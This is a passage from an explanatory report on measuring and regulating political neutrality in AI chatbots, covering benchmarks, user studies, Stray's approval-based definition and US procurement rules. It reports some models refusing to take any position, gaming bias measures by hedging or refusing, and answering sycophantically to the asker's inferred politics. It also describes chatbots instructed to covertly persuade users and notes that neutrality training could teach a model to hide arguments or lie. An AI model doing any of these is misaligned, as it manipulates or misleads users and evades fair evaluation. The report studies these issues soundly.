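|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

If the three grades are evenly spaced, a model with slight bias in every pair would score 50% on sentiment. Every leading model scored lower, even Gemini, which reliably gave both sides in the Post's test but scored 40.5% here. The two tests differ, since many of Phan's prompts are requests for a one-sided argument, but a model can evidently be good at listing viewpoints and still argue for them unevenly.

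A model can game the first measure by hedging on everything, because it then treats both sides alike. Refusing or avoiding questions can also make it look even-handed. A model that eagerly argues whatever the prompt suggests scores high on helpfulness but low on sentiment.

The second measure has a misleading name. It averages the helpfulness of individual answers, so a model that fully helped the left and never helped the right would score 50%, the same as a model that gave everybody partial help. The sentiment score is the main way to detect unequal treatment.

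To reduce the bias, Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on roughly 500 prompts for each measure. On the sentiment prompts, a judge placed each answer on a five-point scale between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer, and answers at the midpoint earned the highest reward. The training multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, so a useless answer earned nothing however balanced it was. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers during training and GPT-5.5 judged the results, which makes it less likely that the model learned only what one judge scores highly.

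This is the best evidence that developers can build something like uniform neutrality without making a model evasive. It is compatible with the claim that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because the training creates a midpoint instead of discovering one. If the left-leaning sample is mild and the right-leaning sample is extreme, halfway between them is a fairly conservative answer. But the improvement from 20.9% to 61.5% is large, and a developer can see without a perfect midpoint that the Christianity and Islam answers should be more alike.

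### Answers that depend on who asks

Several studies find that models also fall well short of uniform neutrality when different users ask the same question. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) compared six models' answers to Pew Research survey questions with those of real Democrats and Republicans. On the 500 most partisan questions, the models were closer to Democrats 70–77% of the time. That fell to 14–43% when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican", and rose to 85–93% when the prompt identified the asker as a progressive Democrat.

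The paper emphasizes that the models moved about eight times as far for the Republican as for the Democrat. Much of this gap arose because the models started on the left and had little room to move further left. Reflective neutrality depends on where the answers end up, and by that standard the treatment was less lopsided. Both users mostly got answers from their own side, although the Democrat got them more reliably.

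So models already show a rough form of reflective neutrality, probably because of *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with users that models learn from human ratings. Developers would have to make this habit more even to achieve reflective neutrality, or train it out to achieve uniform neutrality.

The result also complicates the usual finding that models lean left. Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. With no information about the asker, the models chose the answer Democrats prefer 75% of the time, and they usually identified the asker as a researcher or pollster. Some of the measured lean may therefore come from models fitting their answers to an academic they assume is asking. This is a practical version of Raz's baseline problem, because a model may assume an asker when the prompt doesn't describe one, so a test can't leave the asker out.

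A user's wording can change a model's answers even if the user never mentions a party. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found that swapping loaded terms, such as "illegal immigrants" for "undocumented migrants", changed which side a model supported in 16.9% of paired questions for open-weight models (those anyone can download). The figure for closed models was 4.2%, so developers can evidently do a lot to limit the effect.

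Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, came closer to ordinary use. In 7,500 conversations with systems from six developers, scripted users revealed their politics through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, the systems behaved very differently:

- OpenAI's GPT took a position and matched it to the user's politics.
- Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone.
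- Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, though it didn't adopt their views.
- Grok agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers.

GPT's behavior is close to reflective neutrality, while Gemma achieves uniform neutrality by refusing. Claude and Grok achieve neither, because the kind of treatment they give a user depends on the user's politics. An audit that didn't vary the user's politics would miss this. Timoneda also found that five of the six systems kept the same position on climate change and Nazism for every user, so a system can adapt to users on contested topics without doing so on settled ones.

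### Whether warnings protect users

The transparency techniques rely on users to correct for a bias once they know about it. Fisher and colleagues doubt that users will, based on an experiment in which 299 Americans talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 about obscure political topics and how to divide a city's budget. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Only 54% of the people with a biased chatbot noticed the bias, and noticing it didn't seem to reduce its effect.

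Warning people before the conversation starts seems to help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two randomized experiments with 3,208 Americans. Every participant talked to a chatbot instructed to change their mind. Some first read a short warning that chatbots can have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively. The warnings cut the change in people's views by about 48%.

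In the second experiment, some people also learned which way the chatbot would argue. This made no significant difference. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the specific one reduced it by 3.5. The estimates are imprecise, so naming the direction could still help modestly. But if the result holds, it weakens the case for describing the particular bias, as output transparency requires. A general warning might provide most of the benefit, and developers wouldn't have to measure the bias in each answer, which is difficult.

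A label that only identifies the author does much less. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*, reports on an experiment with over 1,500 Americans. The messages moved people's views of various policies by almost 10 points, and it made no difference whether the label named an AI or a human expert, even though most people believed the label. The British experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also found that an "AI-generated" label had no effect. People seem to discount a message when they have a reason to suspect the motives behind it, and they apparently don't see AI authorship as such a reason.

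A warning may make people discount even a fair answer. Orchinik and Rand's study didn't test this, because every chatbot in it was trying to persuade. Participants' trust in AI in general didn't fall significantly, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out the problem.

How much a chatbot's lean matters depends on how far it moves opinion in normal use. The best evidence comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because nobody has to sit through a chatbot's argument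 in normal use.

This weakens the argument that neutrality is needed to prevent manipulation, at least for covert bias. It doesn't show that the effect is zero, though. The experiment covered one policy, while a model with a general lean would push users the same way on many, and a shift of one percentage point can decide a close election. It also doesn't affect the argument from equal respect, because a conservative whose chatbot writes better arguments for the other side has a complaint even if nobody changes their mind.

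### Whether the market is diverse

Neutrality through diversity depends on having systems with different leanings, and so far few lean right. In *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Brookings researchers report testing seven chatbots on two political quizzes in about autumn 2025. The mainstream ones still leaned left when they answered, although Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused. Grok had moved right on one quiz but came out as an "establishment liberal" on the other.

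The two chatbots from conservative companies show how hard it is to deliberately give a model a different political lean. Arya, from the social media site Gab, scored as the most conservative model on both quizzes, but it gave inconsistent answers to 42.5% of the questions and sometimes garbled the words. Truth Social's Truth Search runs on Perplexity, a general-purpose AI search engine. It cited mainly conservative outlets but still scored as liberal.

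Even Arya's conservatism may depend on the test. When Schaul asked it open questions several months later, it gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in that test, but even more of its answers were wholly left-leaning. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its rivals, or even from their outputs. If so, new companies won't add much diversity to the market unless they train their models differently.

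Ordinary Americans see a similar pattern. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed models' answers to a representative sample of 10,000 people and asked which way each answer slanted. In the late summer 2025 results, which Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*, people rated every major model except Gemini as left-leaning, and Grok as the most left-leaning. Republicans saw more slant than Democrats did, but even Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models.

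The same study casts doubt on whether people want partisan chatbots. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers highest in quality when they seemed unslanted, though partisans preferred a slant toward their own side to one against it. Some of the preference for neutrality may be an illusion, since people often see no slant in an answer they agree with. But if the preference is mostly real, competition will push companies toward balance within each system, and partisan chatbots may never attract enough users to create the varied market that neutrality through diversity requires.

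## The opposing view that neutrality can be defined and measured

Some researchers and officials treat neutrality as a standard that a chatbot can meet or fail. The most carefully worked-out version of this view is in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025). Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, posted it on February 4, 2025, before Fisher and colleagues posted their preprint, so it is not a reply to them.

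### Maximum equal approval

A chatbot held to the standard of never changing anyone's political views would be penalized even when people changed their minds because they had learned something. Stray points out that a developer could train for this standard by measuring how conversations shift people's voting intentions and penalizing any shift. The model would learn to hide good arguments, or even to lie, whenever the truth might change someone's mind.

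Objectivity fails because a chatbot can mislead people using only true statements, by omitting key facts or cherry-picking examples. Somebody has to decide which facts matter most, and telling a model to be objective doesn't settle that.

Stray's alternative builds on Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy. Wikipedia's editors aim for text that all the major parties to a dispute can accept as an accurate and reasonably complete account of their views, even if they still disagree with each other. To measure this, Stray would survey people on each side and ask whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, among others. The best answer has the highest approval that all sides can reach equally, a standard Stray calls *maximum equal approval*.

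Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, give a formal version. For a question x and an answer y, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the approval scores from the two sides. An answer is on the *Pareto frontier*, P(x), if no other possible answer scores higher with one side without scoring lower with the other. The neutral answer y\* is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the scores:

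y\* = arg min |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, for y in P(x)

The definition needs both parts. If it required only equal scores, an answer that everybody hated equally would count as neutral. A partisan rant would also count if the definition required only the frontier, as long as no other answer pleased that party more.

If the frontier is continuous and each side has some answer it likes more than the other side does, the frontier crosses the line s₁ = s₂ at exactly one point. Stray and colleagues expect the frontier to be roughly continuous, because small changes in wording shift approval slightly. So a neutral answer should always exist for two sides, but it may not be popular. Stray guesses that the best answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might get only 20% approval from each side.

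Iwasa's three-person example is less of a problem here because a writer can change an answer in many ways rather than only adjusting one number, so three groups could in principle approve of the answer equally. Stray and colleagues think their definition extends to more than two sides, although they tested it only with two.

### The PARETO study

To test the definition, Stray and colleagues recruited 7,434 Americans and chose 20 issues that depend mainly on values, such as abortion and gun control. For each issue they took ten real Reddit posts, from neutral questions to angry ones, and lightly edited them into prompts. Five models each answered every prompt as they normally would. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a *balanced* one, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about tradeoffs. This produced 1,600 answers.

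Each participant stated a position on four of the issues and rated one answer about each, without knowing which model wrote it. The scores below measure agreement with "I approve of this AI response", from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). The last column counts the issues on which each kind of answer came closest to maximum equal approval.

| Answer | Conservative approval | Liberal approval | Issues won, of 20 |
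|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |

Suppose these averages were the scores for a single question. Grok's gap is 0.01, the same as the balanced answer's, but both sides prefer the balanced answer by 0.08, so Grok's answer is not on the frontier and can't be the neutral one. GPT's default answer is on the frontier, because the only answer liberals like more gets just 0.47 from conservatives, but GPT's gap is 0.12. The balanced answer is on the frontier and has the smallest gap, so it is the neutral one. The results for individual issues are similar. The balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues,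 and Grok's was on it for just one.

The same model wrote GPT's default answers and the balanced ones, so a simple instruction was enough to raise approval by 0.08 among conservatives while lowering it by only 0.03 among liberals. This counts against the view that biased training data puts balance out of reach. Each side's approval of the balanced answer was also only about 0.06 lower than its approval of the answer that argued its own case.

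The approval was lukewarm, though, since the score of 0.68 is slightly below the 0.75 that stands for "agree" on this scale. About 19 people rated each answer, which is too few to identify the neutral answer to any particular question. The study instead compares styles of answer, averaged over ten prompts per issue.

Participants also rated answers that argued only for their own side about as fair as balanced ones, with a difference of 2% or less. People are evidently bad at noticing unfairness that favors them, so a developer who surveyed only one side would learn very little about fairness. Maximum equal approval can work only because it uses ratings from both sides.

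On some issues, people objected to balance itself. The balanced answer lost 26% of conservative approval on abortion and 14% of liberal approval on moving police funding to social services, compared with answers that took each group's side. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant complained that there are not two sides to school vouchers.

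The study covered only the United States and only questions of value, so it doesn't show whether approval is a good guide on questions of fact. Stray and colleagues hope that each side will object to misleading arguments from the other, which would push answers toward the truth, but they leave this for future work. Such objections wouldn't help with falsehoods that both sides like, such as the idea that the government can expand a popular benefit without anybody paying for it.

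### Where this view departs from Fisher and colleagues

Fisher and colleagues' formulas mostly describe the text of an answer, such as which viewpoints it contains, while Stray and colleagues define neutrality by how people receive it. An answer can meet one definition and fail the other. Suppose conservatives distrust all AI, and so give an approval score of 0.60 to an answer that treats both sides identically, while liberals give it 0.70. To equalize approval, a developer would have to improve the conservative arguments or weaken the liberal ones, and the answer would no longer treat both sides equally. Stray and colleagues recognized that this could happen, and on average it didn't. But if one side's trust in AI collapsed, their definition would require developers to favor that side.

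The two groups also disagree about refusing to answer. Fisher and colleagues rate refusal as fair but not useful. Stray and colleagues allow that it may be a valid form of neutrality, but a refusal fails their own standard whenever some answer would please both sides more. Such an answer probably existed for all 20 issues in their study, although they didn't test any refusals.

Stray thinks neutrality through diversity isn't enough, because it puts people in bubbles of views they already like and because no company can work out the right stance on every dispute in every country. Stray and colleagues would rather have one source that everybody trusts than a separate trusted source for each hostile group. But they don't think every AI should be neutral, only that the public needs some widely trusted systems that are, so the disagreement about the market is narrower than it first appears. They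 don't dwell on the drawback that a shared source's mistakes reach everybody.

Maximum equal approval doesn't need a political center, or even a single left-right scale, because the sides can differ by issue. In the study, opinions on labor unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main liberal-conservative divide. But somebody still has to decide which groups count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest a method that divides a population into k positions and guarantees representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. Choosing k is a political decision, because a group with 20% of the population is guaranteed representation if k is 5 but not if k is 4.

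Stray and colleagues also consider the objection that treating unequal groups equally preserves the inequality. They reply that less powerful groups are often minorities, and that equal approval gives a small group as much weight as a large one. They add that people usually disagree about which side has power. Both replies are reasonable, but the first works only for groups big enough to count as a side.

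### Whether approval refutes the impossibility claim

Fisher and colleagues would probably reply that people can approve of an answer that is not impartial. An answer that satisfies the two largest camps but ignores socialists and libertarians favors some viewpoints over others, however well it scores. They could also point out that the balanced answer is an example of reasonable pluralism, one of their own techniques, so the study is good evidence for that technique.

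Stray would probably reply that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of people who disagree. On this view, an answer that does this as well as possible is neutral in the sense that matters, even if it also takes a position on how to discuss politics. Stray compares this to the work of professional mediators, who try to favor everyone equally.

The study doesn't test the broadest claim, that nobody can discuss politics without taking some position, and no survey could. But it weakens the argument from subjectivity, which holds that what one group sees as neutral, another sees as biased. The two sides approved of the balanced answer almost equally, and their approval closely tracked their ratings of bias and fairness.

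Maximum equal approval also partly answers Raz's baseline problem. Once a developer has chosen the sides and the survey question, they can test whether a change brought an answer closer to the standard. The developer still has to choose a baseline, but critics can see the choice and argue about it. Nobody could confirm that an answer is the best possible one, since that would mean testing every alternative, so Stray's followers would also be approximating, though with a clearer idea of what they were trying to approximate.

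### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government already requires neutrality from its suppliers. The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on July 23, allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". Models must be nonpartisan tools, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into the outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

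The order is less demanding than it sounds. Its rule for developers covers only intentional bias, so it mainly requires neutral intent, which the impossibility arguments don't rule out. The order also requires vendors to be open about ideological judgments, but they can comply by disclosing a model's standing instructions or test results. That is system transparency, which Fisher and colleagues rate as failing on fairness.

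The order itself is hardly neutral, since the only dogma it names is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), in which it includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) dropped the words "such as DEI" when it restated the principle that December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to write both principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026.

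Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents, including an acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, and OMB gives the example of comparing pairs of political prompts, as Phan and colleagues do. A vendor that refuses to fix violations can lose its contract. But OMB sets no passing score and doesn't explain how to recognize a neutral answer, so agencies have wide discretion.

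Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors test themselves and that agencies need to revise existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok also doubts that the administration applies the rule evenly, since agencies kept using Grok after civil society groups, including Hickok's own, complained to OMB about the model's conspiratorial answers. Selective enforcement would turn a neutrality rule into a way of favoring one side.

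The policy was still expanding in late 2026. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that an October 20 memo to military buyers described compliance as mandatory and provided contract templates for them to adapt. OMB's guidance expires in December 2027 unless its director extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, has been writing its own contract language. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*, a March draft called for contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure compliance with the principles, while the June draft required them to ensure it. A company can honestly promise to try to be impartial, but if Fisher and colleagues are right, it can't honestly promise complete impartiality.

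Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the revised draft, and the neutrality principles were among the disputed parts (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA made some of the changes that industry groups wanted and set October 19 as the starting date (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

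### Company tests and expert rules

Agencies can rely on vendors' own bias tests, so the quality of those tests matters. OpenAI published one in October 2025, and Anthropic published another in November. Stray and colleagues criticize such tests as proprietary and opaque. They also object that the tests cover only the American left-right divide and don't measure what people think of the answers, and that the companies don't rigorously define "bias" or "neutral".

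Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) make a different criticism of OpenAI's test in *NewsBench*. They argue that it is circular because it derives its criteria partly from models' own outputs. They work with Forum AI, which evaluates AI systems, and they cite the impossibility paper, whose lead author is Jillian Fisher, to argue that AI companies are badly placed to judge their own products.

Forum AI proposes having outside experts write the rules. Andrew Hall, an adviser to Forum AI, argues in its *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* that companies have their own biases and that the government shouldn't rule on individual answers. Forum AI has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the point about conflicts of interest is still a good one.

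The companion paper, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, explains the method. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals discussed real AI answers in long interviews, and the team turned their reasoning into a flowchart. It sorts prompts by type and applies different rules to each:

- If the user asks for one side's case, the model should argue it. Refusing to is a failure of neutrality.
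- If the question contains a false or loaded premise, the model should correct it without overcorrecting.
- If the question is about what people should do, the model should present the positions evenly and not steer the user.

The flowchart ends in a yes-or-no verdict on "approximate neutrality", a term Goldfarb and colleagues use because they think no set of rules can fully resolve what neutrality means. The flowchart resembles the decision tree in the impossibility paper, but that tree classifies a request for a Republican's view under output transparency, while under these rules the model carries it out.

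Wilde and colleagues used an AI judge to apply the rules to four models' answers to 3,135 prompts. The third column compares how many failures leaned each way, excluding those with no clear direction.

| Model, as of May 2026 | Passed neutrality | Lean of the failures | Answers with no false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 4.9 times as many left as right | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 12.7 times as many left as right | 58.9% |
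| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 15.5 times as many left as right | 91.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 4.2 times as many right as left | 57.1% |

Every model passed on most prompts, but the failures were lopsided. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model but only the third most neutral, which suggests that making a model more truthful isn't enough to make it neutral. Small differences in the table mean little, because the judge matched the experts' verdicts only about 86% of the time in a separate check. The neutrality judge was a Claude model, so Claude's score deserves slightly more suspicion than the others.

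The experts agreed with each other fairly well, scoring 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the rules are clear, but it doesn't show that they are neutral, since experts could also agree almost perfectly on whether an answer praises Democrats. The argument that the rules are neutral depends on the political mix of the panel that wrote them, and Goldfarb and colleagues admit that an equally qualified panel might have written different ones. Outsiders can't easily check whether the rules are neutral because Forum AI keeps the full flowcharts and the test questions private, partly so that companies can't train their models to pass.
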